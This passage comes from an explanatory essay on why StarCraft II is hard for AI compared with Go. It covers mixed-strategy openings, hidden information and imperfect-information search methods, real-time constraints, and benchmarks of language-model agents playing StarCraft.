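In the best mixture all three are zero. The second line then gives s = 2r and the third gives g = 1.5r. The probabilities add up to 1, so 4.5r = 1. This means rushing 2/9 of the time, expanding greedily 1/3 of the time and playing safe 4/9 of the time.

To check this, work out how each opening does against the mixture:

- Rush: 2/9 × 50 + 1/3 × 70 + 4/9 × 35 = 50
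- Greedy: 2/9 × 30 + 1/3 × 50 + 4/9 × 60 = 50
- Safe: 2/9 × 65 + 1/3 × 40 + 4/9 × 50 = 50

No opening gains an advantage against the mixture of openings, even if the opponent knows the proportions. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

The mixture doesn't exploit mistakes, though. It wins only half its games against an opponent who always expands greedily, while always rushing that opponent would win 70 percent. But a player who always rushes is predictable too, and wins only 35 percent against safe play.

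A player can memorize this whole strategy in a minute, and getting it wrong doesn't hurt much. Someone who always plays safe wins 40 percent of the time against the best reply. By Blizzard's rating model, a player can make up for that by being about 144 points better at everything else, which is one step as Cauwet and colleagues count them. Always expanding greedily is worse. Against an opponent who always rushes, it is like being about 300 points weaker.

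### The same calculation with real programs

Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues (2021) made this calculation with real programs in *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, first presented in 2016. Their programs played StarCraft: Brood War, the older game, and came from a 2015 tournament at AIIDE, a conference on AI and games. They treated choosing which program would play the entire match as a game of its own. They built a table like the one above from the average results of matches between the programs, and used it to compute the equilibrium. Then they compared ways of choosing a program, some of which followed the equilibrium while others tried to exploit the opponent's habits.

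*Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games* (Tavares, 2017) reports that some of the programs beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Departing from the equilibrium helped against opponents who chose badly, but the equilibrium was better against strong opponents because it protected a player from being exploited in turn.

Tavares and colleagues also built a program called MegaBot, which picked one of three existing programs before each game. They avoided the strongest programs so that any success would come from choosing well. Tournament programs can see their opponent's name, so MegaBot recorded how each of its three programs did against each opponent. It usually picked the one with the best record and sometimes tried another at random. In 2016 it finished seventh of 16 in one tournament and ninth of 22 in another. It did better than any of its three programs, but according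 to Tavares it didn't place higher because none of them could beat the strongest competitors.

MegaBot's results suggest that choosing plans well helps, but that the player's ability to carry them out limits how much. A player who had better plans to choose from, or who carried out the same plans better, would presumably have risen higher.

Each entry in the table was a complete program, so the experiment can't fully show whether one program beat another because it had a better plan or because it controlled its units better. An earlier equilibrium analysis of 13 StarCraft programs drew a similar objection, and its author accepted in the forum thread *Nash equilibriums* that a program might well improve by using a different opening. Tavares notes that the equilibrium guarantees nothing in StarCraft itself, where an opponent can do things that aren't in the table.

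AIUR, another Brood War program, could choose among six types of opening, which makes the effect of the opening easier to see. *AIUR learning results from AIIDE 2015* lists them as cheese (a surprise attack that is risky if the opponent sees it coming), rush, aggressive, fast expansion, macro (building up the economy) and defensive. Against an opponent called Skynet, AIUR rushed in 74 of 90 games and won 91 percent of those. Against another opponent, it chose a fast expansion in 58 of 90 games and won 98 percent of those. The best opening depended on the opponent, but choosing among the six types based on past results was enough to win most games.

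### Why many players think StarCraft II is simpler

AIUR's list resembles the way players talk about openings. They sort most plans into a few families: attack early, attack at a particular moment mid-game, or build up an economy and win later. Each race has many variations, but a new player can learn the families and roughly which beats which in an afternoon. In Go, a player can learn the names of common plans just as quickly, but choosing between them depends on the exact position of the stones across the whole board.

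Experience on the online ladder also supports this view. Coaches often tell beginners to ignore clever plans and concentrate on production, which means constantly building workers, keeping every production building busy and never running out of supply. Players who follow one simple plan with better production than their opponents can climb far up the ladder. The evidence for this is mostly players' personal experience, and we can learn little from it about top professionals, who all produce well.

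AlphaStar gave players another reason to think StarCraft II is strategically simpler than Go. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first took its 37th move for a mistake. AlphaGo's successors made early invasions of the corners popular among professionals, who had avoided them for decades. AlphaStar had a much smaller effect on how people play, although players noticed a few of its unusual habits, such as building more workers than a base can use efficiently. Some commentators concluded that StarCraft II has few deep ideas left to find and that the best players win mainly through control.

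A commenter on the LessWrong post *the unexpected difficulty of comparing alphastar to humans* partly agrees, arguing that AlphaStar's strengths are the same skills that set professionals apart from amateurs.

But the comparison between AlphaGo and AlphaStar is unfair. DeepMind's training kept AlphaStar close to human play, while AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. AlphaStar was also weaker than the best players, so they had less to learn from it. And Go players can study a program like KataGo on their own computers every day, while AlphaStar's opponents played it only a few times before losing access to it. Even so, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, the professional who worked with DeepMind, said after losing to an early version that it had used strategies he had not thought of.

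### What a short list of plans leaves out

Players in the three-opening example choose only once, whereas StarCraft II players can scout and adjust. In 2011 the forum user AirbladeOrange wrote in *RPS in RTS* that many people complained about "rock-paper-scissors" in StarCraft II, and objected that an article describing Brood War in the same terms left out scouting. This is a good objection, because a player in the example who always saw the other's opening in time to choose the best reply would win at least 60 percent of games, whatever the opponent did.

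Scouting also lets a short list of openings lead to a long list of strategies. Suppose a player picks one of three openings, sees which of three things the opponent is doing, and then picks one of three follow-ups. A complete plan needs a follow-up for each thing the player might see, so there are 3 × 3³ = 81 plans. A second round of scouting and choosing raises the number to 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. Most of these plans are bad, and a good player never lists them, so the number doesn't measure depth any more than the number of positions does.

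Scouting also gives players a reason to deceive each other. A player can hide an important building in a remote corner, or start an expansion in front of an enemy scout, then cancel it and get most of its cost back. The opponent then has to judge whether what they saw was meant to mislead them. Go has traps too, but an opponent who reads ahead well enough can find them on the board.

Plans also have to change during the game. An early attack that does little damage leaves the attacker with a smaller economy, and an opponent who switches to aircraft can make an army without anti-air weapons useless. *Strategic Reasoning in Complex Zero-Sum Computer Games* (Tavares, 2018) describes a program that switches between existing algorithms during matches of µRTS, a small real-time strategy game made for research. The program consistently beat the best search-based programs. This supports the idea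 that choosing plans during a game is useful, although µRTS is far simpler than StarCraft II.

It isn't clear how much scouting a player needs to do well. Another comment on the LessWrong post claims that the AlphaStar versions on the ladder did not scout. If so, a program can reach Grandmaster level with little scouting, which supports the view that strategy matters less than control. But AlphaStar was well below the champions, and poor scouting may have been one of the reasons. ROA-Star, a later program designed to infer the opponent's strategy, was stronger by its developers' account.

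Scientific American reported in 2019 that DeepMind chose StarCraft II partly for its strategic complexity, and Vinyals and colleagues described a vast space of strategies and counter-strategies that beat one another in cycles. DeepMind had an interest in presenting its test as difficult, but training AlphaStar also gave it good evidence that strategies were hard for a program to discover. The game's strategy could still be simpler than Go's, because a plan that is hard for a program to discover may be easy for a person to understand once someone has found it.

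The claim that StarCraft II is strategically simpler than Go is strongest below the professional level, where better production often beats a better plan. It is weaker for professionals, whose speed and control are similar enough that a well-chosen opening or a successful deception can decide a match. Choosing a good plan probably does take less knowledge and calculation in StarCraft II than in Go, but this judgment is based on players' experience, since the published measures of depth don't separate planning from execution.

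A better test would let two people choose every plan while the same program carried out both players' orders. If stronger players still beat weaker ones across many skill levels, StarCraft II's strategy would be deeper than its critics think.

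## Hidden information

Go has perfect information, which means both players can see the whole state of the game whenever they make a choice. In a game with imperfect information, such as StarCraft II, one player can know something that the other doesn't. This happens in StarCraft II because of the fog of war, and because both players act at once, without seeing what the other is about to do.

In game theory, a player's information set contains every situation that fits what the player has seen and done. A Go player's information set always contains exactly one position. In Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player has two private cards, a player who has just looked at their own cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands, one for each pair among the remaining 50 cards. A StarCraft II player's information set includes every combination of bases and armies that the opponent could have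 by now, which is too many to list.

### The price of scouting

Suppose that two minutes into a game a player sees only their own base and some empty ground around it. The opponent may be producing soldiers for an early attack, or may have spent the same minerals on a second base. The player's screen looks the same in both cases, but the right reply differs. In the invented three-opening game, a safe opening wins 65 percent of games against a rush but only 40 percent against a greedy opening, which the player should answer with a rush.

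Scouting shrinks the information set, but early in the game it usually takes a worker away from mining. A player with 16 workers who sends one across the map loses a sixteenth of their mining income until it returns, and enemy soldiers may kill it first. In the three-opening game, a player who always learned the opponent's opening in time would win at least 60 percent of games instead of 50. Scouting is therefore worthwhile there if the lost income lowers the chance of winning by less than ten points.

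The calculation is harder in a real game because a scout shows the enemy base only for a moment, and the opponent can start producing soldiers as soon as the scout leaves. Players also have to draw conclusions from what they don't see. If the opponent has no second base when most players would have one, the minerals probably went into something else. Go players don't need to scout, because they can see the whole board.

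### Guessing what the fog hides

Every simulation in AlphaGo Zero's search starts from the same known position. A program that can't see the whole position has no single starting point. It can instead fill in the hidden parts at random, in a way that fits what it has observed, and search as if that guess were true. It repeats this with other guesses and picks the move that does best on average. This method, called Perfect Information Monte Carlo, has worked well in card games such as bridge.

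*MAPLE* (Li, Guei et al., 2026) discusses two faults of this method. One is strategy fusion. Suppose the enemy is about to attack one of a player's two bases, and either is equally likely. If the player splits the army between the bases, it wins 60 percent of the time. If the player keeps the army together and sends it to one base later, it wins 90 percent of the time at the right base and 10 percent at the wrong one. Each guess specifies the enemy's target, so in the search the army always goes to the right base and wins 90 percent of the time. The program therefore keeps the army together. But in the real game the player picks the wrong base half the time and wins only 50 percent of the time, so splitting the army was better.

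The same fault makes the method undervalue scouting. Within each guess the program already has complete information, so sending a scout only costs minerals.

The other fault, non-locality, is that the method ignores what the opponent knows. An opponent usually attacks for a reason, so the attack is evidence about what the fog hides.

### A coin game

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows how much hidden information matters with a game small enough to solve by hand. A coin is flipped, and only one player, the holder, sees how it lands. The holder can sell the coin, which on average earns 50 cents if it landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. Or the holder can play, and the other player guesses how the coin landed. The holder loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

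Let h be the probability that the guesser says heads. Playing earns the holder 1 − 2h dollars on average if the coin landed heads, and 2h − 1 if it landed tails. The holder compares this with selling and takes the better option:

| Guesser says heads | Holder's best result after heads | Holder's best result after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $1.00, by playing | −$0.50, by selling | $0.25 |
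| 25% of the time | $0.50, either way | −$0.50, either way | $0 |
| 50% of the time | $0.50, by selling | $0, by playing | $0.25 |
| Always | $0.50, by selling | $1.00, by playing | $0.75 |

The guesser should say heads at random 25 percent of the time. No other strategy does better, because the holder can always average zero by selling every coin. Always making the same guess loses at least 25 cents a game.

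If the sale prices are swapped, so that selling costs 50 cents after heads and earns 50 cents after tails, the guesser should say heads 75 percent of the time. Once the holder has decided to play, though, the coin can still show heads or tails and each guess has the same payoffs as before. The best strategy changes because the sale prices affect which coins the holder chooses to play. A search that only looks forward from the guess can't find this answer, however far ahead it looks.

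StarCraft II players face the same problem when an enemy army moves out early. Whether the attack is a bluff depends partly on how well the opponent could have done by staying home with a strong army or with a weak one.

### Why a position has no single value

AlphaZero's value function gives each position one number, and in Go this number doesn't depend on how likely the player was to choose the moves leading there. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a version of rock-paper-scissors to show that this fails when players have hidden information. The winner gets one point, or two if either player chose scissors, and the loser loses the same amount. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, each choice scores on average:

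- Rock: 2s − p
- Paper: r − 2s
- Scissors: 2p − 2r

All three are zero when r and p are 0.4 and s is 0.2. This is the equilibrium for both players.

Suppose a program looks one move ahead and uses these equilibrium values. It finds that rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero, so it has no reason to prefer the right mixture to playing rock every time. But an opponent who noticed that it always played rock would always play paper. Rock is worth zero only if the program doesn't play it too often. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) also makes the point that correct equilibrium values for every position are not enough to find the best strategy.

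A program can avoid this by attaching values to beliefs instead of positions. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) explains that a value depends on what each player believes about the current state and about the other players' beliefs. Brown and Bakhtin's team at Facebook illustrate the idea with a card game in which each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. They then imagine a version in which only a referee sees the cards. Players announce how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's real card. Both players can then work out how likely each player is to hold each card, and neither knows more than the other.

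A position in this new game consists of 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold, and a move consists of 156 probabilities. The team's program, ReBeL, searches such positions and beat a top professional at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with no cap on bets.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that such methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. In hold'em, a player has one of only 1,326 possible hands. A StarCraft II program would need a probability for every base and army the opponent might have, which is impossible.

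### What AlphaStar did instead

AlphaStar's network includes a long short-term memory, a component that carries a summary of past observations from one moment to the next. This lets it respond to an enemy building that a scout saw three minutes ago. The network outputs probabilities for its possible actions, so it can vary its choices, as the guesser in the coin game must. AlphaStar does not search ahead or list what the fog might hide.

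Hidden information still made training harder. AlphaStar's training makes an action more likely if the game then goes better than the value function predicted, and less likely if it goes worse. If the opponent is secretly preparing a rush, a value function that uses only the player's own view may rate the position as good until the attack arrives. Training then makes the player's actions just before the attack less likely, although the player made the mistake minutes earlier.

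Vinyals and colleagues therefore gave the value function the opponent's observations as well as the player's own. This was fair to human opponents because AlphaStar uses the value function only in training. To measure the effect, they trained agents against fixed opponents on one map, with Protoss on both sides. Agents won 82 percent of their games on average when trained with the opponent's information, and 22 percent when trained without it.

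This is a large difference, but the policy saw only its own side in both cases. The experiment therefore shows how much the fog disrupts learning when it also limits the value function, not how much better AlphaStar would play if it could see the whole map.

### Predicting the next five seconds

*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a short look-ahead to a program based on a language model. The language model proposes an action based on a text description of what the player can see. A second model, StarWM, predicts what the player will see five seconds later if they take that action. The language model can then use the prediction to revise the action.

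In one example, the language model proposes a building that raises the supply limit. StarWM predicts that this will leave only 50 minerals, although the player still has room for 18 more supply. The language model trains a worker instead.

The team tested the program against three levels of StarCraft II's built-in opponent, with 20 games at each level. Adding StarWM raised the win rate of the larger of two language models from 20 to 50 percent against Hard, from 25 to 40 percent against Harder, and from 20 to 50 percent against VeryHard. The 15-point gain against Harder is only three games, but across all three levels the program won 28 of 60 games instead of 13, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

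Most of the improvement seems to come from better management of the player's own economy. StarWM predicted the positions of the player's own units and buildings much better than copying the current view would. For the enemy's side, it did slightly worse than copying, with an average error of 18.1 against 16.1. Also giving it earlier observations helped only a little. StarWM therefore did little to solve the problem of hidden information.

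Part of the gain came from having the language model reconsider its actions. Against VeryHard, a smaller language model won none of 20 games when it acted immediately, one when it reconsidered without a prediction, and four when it used StarWM. The game paused while the models ran, for nearly 12 seconds per decision with the smaller model.

### Go with hidden stones

Phantom Go is useful for testing how much hidden information matters because it adds only that feature to Go. Neither player sees the other's stones. A referee keeps the real board, rejects illegal moves and announces captures. A player who tries an occupied point learns that a stone is there and chooses another point.

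Programs were good at Phantom Go long before AlphaGo. *Learning opening books in partially observable games* (Cazenave, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that places the opponent's unseen stones at random, plays the game out with random moves, and repeats this thousands of times for each possible move. It uses no neural network or search tree. It played at the level of strong human Go players and won all three of its exhibition games against strong players at the 2011 European Go Congress. At that time, programs were still much weaker than the best professionals at ordinary Go.

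This suggests that hiding the stones hurts people at least as much as it hurts programs. The evidence is weak, though, because three games is a small sample and the opponents may have had little practice at Phantom Go.

Cazenave's team also tested how much randomness matters by fixing the program's random numbers, which gave it one fixed way of playing. On a 9 by 9 board, the best fixed version they found won 54 percent of its games against the original program, but only 0.1 percent against an opponent who could try 16 fixed versions for each color and keep the most successful ones. A mixture of versions, chosen by computing an equilibrium, won 52 percent against the original program and 42 percent against the tougher opponent.

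Li and colleagues adapted AlphaZero's search to the same game. Their program, MAPLE, guesses five complete boards and uses one search tree for all of them, averaging the network's evaluations. This reduces strategy fusion, because the program has to choose one line of play for all five boards. On a 9 by 9 board, MAPLE won 88 percent of games against a pool of other programs, compared with 59 percent for an earlier AlphaZero-style program that searched each guessed board separately. The result doesn't show how MAPLE would do against people.

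### Poker, chess in the fog, and Stratego

Hidden information is probably not the main reason StarCraft II is hard, because programs have beaten the best players in several other games that hide a lot. In 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus became the first to beat top professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points.

Fog of War chess hides much more information than poker. Each player sees only the squares their own pieces can move to, and a million positions are often consistent with what a player has seen. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human player 16 games to four. Before each move, Obscuro randomly samples at most a few hundred of these positions and builds a small game tree from them. It then computes an approximate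 equilibrium and sometimes chooses at random between two or three good moves.

Obscuro ran on consumer hardware, but it relied on two advantages that aren't available in StarCraft II. It kept a full list of the possible positions in memory, and it judged positions with Stockfish, a very strong program for ordinary chess.

The board game Stratego has even more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and the opponent learns a piece's type only when it fights. DeepMind spent years on the game, but its program was still weaker than the best human players. In 2025 Sokota and colleagues' program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Training it cost only a few thousand dollars.

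Ataraxos learns by self-play, without human games. A separate network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what the player has seen so far. Before each move, the program uses this network to generate likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves against each arrangement, and adjusts its policy according to the results.

The match with Niemeijer was also a harder test than AlphaStar's games on the ladder. It lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned a bonus for every win or draw.

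### How much of the difficulty this explains

The results in Stratego show that a program can become stronger than any person despite a huge amount of hidden information, but they came six years after AlphaStar. In 2019 nobody had a search method that worked with this much hidden information. This was a serious handicap, since search had added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating.

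But even without the fog of war, DeepMind could not simply have used AlphaGo's method. Ataraxos trained on a simulator that runs millions of moves a second, and it only has to move one piece at a time. StarCraft II is much slower to simulate, and players can give far more kinds of orders.

Seeing everything also doesn't help a program much if it plays badly. Warcraft III's "insane" computer opponent sees the whole map, yet it lost most of its games against the agent trained on one desktop computer.

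Generals.io is the closest of these games to StarCraft II, and its best agent uses no search. Straka, Lisý and Schmid, who trained it, found that part of its network had learned to track the hidden enemy general. They divided the map into blocks of 3 by 3 squares. After the armies had met, but before the agent had seen the general, that part of the network identified the right block or a neighboring one on 79 percent of turns, compared with 12 percent for random guessing. The agent learned this from self-play alone, without a separate network for predicting what the fog hides.

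However, the fog in Generals.io hides less than the fog in StarCraft II. A scoreboard shows each player's total army and territory, so a player can tell whether the opponent is expanding, while a StarCraft II player has to send a scout to find out.

Because of hidden information, DeepMind could not search in StarCraft II the way it had in Go, and it needed the opponent's observations to train AlphaStar well. Hidden information is probably not the main obstacle, though, because programs have overcome it in games with fewer possible actions and faster simulators.

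## Real time

Go players take turns, and the board stays the same until someone places a stone. StarCraft II advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, or 22.4 a second, whether or not the players have given any orders. People often call the game continuous, which isn't strictly true, but the steps are too short for a person to notice.

The term "real time" covers three differences from Go: the time steps are short, both players move at once, and the game keeps running while a player thinks, so slow decisions are a disadvantage. These can occur separately. Rock-paper-scissors has simultaneous moves but no time pressure, and a single-player driving game has time pressure but no opponent.

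### Short time steps

A ten-minute game of StarCraft II has about 13,400 steps, while a game of Go has about 200 moves. StarCraft II players don't need to make a decision at every step, though. The first learning programs that Vinyals and colleagues tested on the game in 2017 acted once every eight steps, or nearly three times a second. AlphaStar made decisions about as often, for a total of about 1,600 in ten minutes, compared with about 100 for a Go player in a whole game.

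Because the steps are short, a search has to go much deeper to cover the same share of the game. Looking 20 moves ahead in Go covers a tenth of a typical game. Looking 20 AlphaStar decisions ahead covers 7.4 seconds, or about one percent of a ten-minute game. Most buildings take longer than that to finish, so the search would end before showing whether a new building was a good idea.

### Simultaneous moves

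Both StarCraft II players can give orders in the same step, and neither sees the other's order before choosing. In principle this makes the game like rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses, but very little happens in a 45-millisecond step. If an enemy army turns left just as a player sends soldiers to the right, the player can turn them around a few steps later and lose almost no ground.

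Simultaneous moves matter more when a player can't take a decision back quickly. A unit that fires at the wrong target has to reload before it can fire again, and in Furtak and Buro's small simulated battles, players did better by choosing some targets at random. Bigger commitments, such as which building to put up first, are also made simultaneously, but players have to guess what their opponent chose mainly because of the fog of war. If both players could see the whole map, each would quickly see the other's building going up and could still change plans.

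### The cost of thinking

Go tournaments use clocks too, but the position doesn't change while a player thinks. KataGo had 20 seconds for each move in its July 2026 match. A StarCraft II game advances 448 steps in that time, which is long enough to lose a battle, so any plan that took 20 seconds to work out would be out of date.

Tree search is difficult in StarCraft II because the game takes far more computing to simulate than Go. The time limit alone doesn't rule it out. AlphaGo Zero ran its 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, which is nine steps of StarCraft II, and AlphaStar waited nearly that long between observations.

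AlphaStar's training gives a rough idea of how much computing time simulation takes. Each agent's 50,000 decisions a second, spread over about 4,200 processor cores, come to 4.4 seconds of play per core per second, or half that if the 50,000 includes repeats. Even if a program stored every position in its search tree, so that each of 1,600 simulations had to play out only one new decision, it would still have to simulate about 590 seconds of play. That would take one core two to four and a half minutes.

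The game can probably run faster than this, because in training it also had to wait for the neural network. But a program on one core would need the game to run hundreds of times faster to finish the search before its next decision. The program would also have to guess what the fog of war hides.

### How AlphaStar handled time

AlphaStar runs its network once for each decision. According to Vinyals and colleagues, each decision specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. The program can therefore look again quickly during a fight and wait longer when little is happening. Adding these delays to a basic network trained only to imitate human games raised its win rate against a strong built-in opponent from 0 to 7 percent. Other changes to the network later raised it to 87 percent, so timing was a small part of the improvement.

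When AlphaStar played people, its actions took effect about 110 milliseconds after it saw the game. This delay came from sending data back and forth, preparing the input and running the network. The wait until its next look at the game averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds, and AlphaStar couldn't look sooner if something unexpected happened.

If every wait lasted exactly 370 milliseconds, a surprise would come halfway through one on average, and AlphaStar would respond after 185 + 110 milliseconds, or about 0.3 seconds. People take a similar time, roughly a quarter of a second, to react to a simple signal.

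But the waits varied, and this makes the average response slower. Suppose that nine waits in ten last 0.2 seconds and the tenth lasts 1.9 seconds, which also gives an average of 0.37. The long waits are rare, but they take up 0.19 of every 0.37 seconds, so about half of all surprises fall in one of them. The average time until the next look is

(average of the squared wait) / (2 × average wait) = 0.397 / 0.74 ≈ 0.54 seconds

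Including the other 0.11 seconds, the response takes about 0.65 seconds on average and two seconds, or 45 game steps, in the worst case. These waits are invented, but DeepMind's diagram gives a typical wait of about 200 milliseconds, so a mix of many short waits and a few long ones is plausible.

A delay like this does little harm if the surprise is a scout arriving at the base. It can do a lot of harm if enemy soldiers drop in among the workers, because a player who moves the workers away half a second late may lose many of them. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, the professional player who worked with DeepMind, noticed that AlphaStar sometimes missed something when he did several things at once. He attributed this to its limited view of the map, but its fixed waits may have contributed.

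### Training in a world that stands still

The delay of 110 milliseconds existed only in live play, where the game kept running while the network computed its decision. During training, the game advanced when the decision was ready, so AlphaStar learned to play without the delay.

The standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning assumes that the situation doesn't change while the program chooses an action. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this assumption suits board games but not problems where the situation keeps changing. Researchers usually get around the mismatch by pausing the simulation or by making the program so fast that the delay hardly matters.

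The paper proposes a framework in which the program has exactly one time step to choose an action. An action chosen in one step takes effect in the next, so the program has to account for the action already under way. A learning method built for this framework outperformed a leading standard method on control tasks, both in real time and in the usual setup, where the task pauses while the program chooses.

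The shortcut was mostly harmless for AlphaStar, since 110 milliseconds is only two or three game steps. It is a much bigger problem for language models, which may write pages of reasoning before they act.

### Language models against the clock

Programs that use language models to play StarCraft II typically pause the game at each decision, as Zhang and colleagues did. *Orak* (2025), a set of tests in 12 video games, shows how much the pause helps. With StarCraft II running live on the hard setting, all three models tested scored zero. On the easy setting, all three had perfect scores with the game paused, but only GPT-4o did so live. It took about 27 seconds to respond, while the game advanced some 600 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 99 seconds.

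These models may also have failed for other reasons, so a fair test has to change only the game's speed. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) did this in *Gym-Anything-RT* with 100 small visual games, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. They ran each game at normal speed, slowed down and paused. The table shows the share of games that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved at the highest difficulty, with a lot of reasoning before each action and with little.

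| Speed of the game | Much reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9% | 8% |
| 64 times slower | 57% | 42% |
| Paused | 75% | 58% |

Reasoning longer made almost no difference at normal speed, because the benefit of a better decision was about equal to the harm of a later one. It helped a lot once the game slowed down. Time pressure was therefore the main obstacle for this model, but the weaker GPT-6 Luna solved only 30 percent of the games across all difficulty levels even when they were paused. A person who had never seen the games solved nine of 20 at normal speed.

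*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using the available time in three simple games. Each game advances after the model has produced a fixed amount of text, and takes a default action if the model hasn't chosen one. One agent reasoned at length and then carried out a plan of several moves. Its score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, out of 1, as the time per step shrank to an eighth. In Snake, it steered into a wall because its plan was for a position the snake had already left. The other agent always answered within one step. Shorter steps didn't affect it, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became more complicated, because it grabbed the nearest food and trapped itself.

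The team then ran a slow model that kept planning alongside a fast one that acted in every step and could read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. Under the same increase in time pressure, the combination's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

*JEV-Star* (2026) applies a similar division of labor to StarCraft II without pausing the game. A fast model called JEV chooses actions, with at most one request a second, and GPT-6 sets longer-term goals about once a minute. Together they beat the built-in opponent once each at levels 5 and 6 and twice at level 7, then lost at level 8. Level 8 is probably the first that cheats, since the top three of the game's ten levels get extra resources or can see more than they should. Without the planner, JEV couldn't finish off the level 2 opponent within 20 minutes. These are only six games, but they show that a program can use a slow model in StarCraft II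 if something faster handles the moment-to-moment play.

The value of speed depends on the game. In the fighting game Street Fighter, agents that responded 20 percent faster consistently beat slower ones, according to *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025). The paper notes that the game has fairly limited strategic depth, so even small models can find good actions if they are quick enough. In the team game League of Legends, *LOLPlay* (2026) found that a slower model did better. GPT-6 Astra took 7.5 seconds per response and completed 25 percent of the tasks, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 2.8 seconds and completed 5.6 percent. Many of the faster model's actions had no useful effect.

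*The World Won't Wait* (2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, did better than the faster Jev in five of six types of game when the games were paused. Slower models often make better decisions, but in real time those decisions may come too late to be useful.

### Brood War Bench

*Brood War Bench* (Swerdlow, September 2026) reported 171 matches between language-model agents in StarCraft: Brood War. The agents could not pause the game, so it continued while they reasoned. Each system played 18 games, which fits 19 systems each playing every other once. Some systems were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

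Older models tended to play as if the game had turns, and opponents destroyed them while they were still deciding what to do. In the most extreme run, Grok 4.6 issued six batches of commands in 43 minutes, about one every seven minutes, and never produced a soldier. Brood War runs at about 24 steps a second, so the game advanced roughly 10,000 steps for each batch.

Other agents benefited from their opponents' slowness. OpenAI's models often sent a worker across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. One worker does little damage, and a person would chase it off and carry on. But the opposing agents often spent dozens of seconds reasoning about it while doing nothing else.

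GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of its games at the highest reasoning setting, making about 13 actions a minute, while even slow human players usually make 30. It won 16 games at the medium setting and 14 at the lowest, although it acted twice as often at the lowest setting as at the highest. More reasoning didn't help Codex 5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, which won 11 games at the highest setting, 13 at the medium one and 12 at the lowest. Differences of one or two games out of 18 could easily be chance.

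Astra's opponents were slow too, so its record doesn't show that thinking time matters little. A fast opponent would have exploited Astra's pauses. *OmniGameArena* (2026), which adds each model's response time to the game clock, found that when both sides have the same delay, the margins shrink but the ranking hardly changes.

Swerdlow judged that none of the agents played beyond a beginner's level, and that a beginner using one well-known early attack would have beaten them all. Slowness was one reason. Another was that some agents split the work among copies of the model, one for the economy, one for production and one for the army. These copies rarely exchanged information, so the one controlling the army sent each new soldier into battle alone.

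### Thinking before the game

A player can save time during a game by doing much of the thinking in advance. Professional players work out their plans between games and practice them until the right response takes hardly any thought. AlphaStar's 44 days of training served the same purpose, and the network could then use what it had learned in a single run.

Language models can prepare by writing a program. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write and run code during their small games, it solved 31 percent of them at normal speed, compared with 9 percent when it could not. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in the picture and clicked it within 200 milliseconds.

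In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), language models did all their thinking before the match. Each model had one hour to write a Brood War program, with practice games along the way, and the finished program then played without the model's help. The best programs, written by GPT-6 Astra, won only 7 percent of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. People have spent years on the strongest Brood War programs, so a one-hour limit understates what the models could do. But the result suggests that a lot of StarCraft's difficulty remains even when thinking takes no game time.

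### Go on a running clock

If real-time play were the main reason StarCraft II is hard for AI, it should make Go hard too. In a version of Go where each player can place one stone every second, whether or not the opponent has moved, a player who thinks for 20 seconds gives the opponent 20 free moves.

If Go players could place a stone every 45 milliseconds, the game would be terrible for people but not for programs. AlphaGo Zero needed only 0.4 seconds for its full search, so it would still have time for about 180 simulations a move. Even without any search, its network had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015.

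Letting both players move at once would be a bigger change. The game would need a rule for when both choose the same point, and a program would sometimes have to pick its move at random to avoid being predictable. Existing Go programs would need a new search method and new training. But each move would be visible a moment later, so a program would have much less to guess than in Stratego or Fog of War chess, where programs already beat the best players. Go on a running clock would probably be somewhat harder for AI than ordinary Go but much easier than StarCraft II.

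### StarCraft II with a pause button

StarCraft II has always been able to wait for learning programs during training, but it was still hard to learn. The programs that Vinyals and colleagues tested in 2017 acted every eight steps, with no time pressure, and made no significant progress on the full game. AlphaStar needed human games to learn well even though the game waited for its decisions. The running clock therefore explains little of why StarCraft II is hard to learn.

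Pausing matches would help language models a great deal, as the *Orak* results show, but it wouldn't be enough for them to play well. Zhang and colleagues' best program had such a pause and still lost more than half its games against the built-in opponent.

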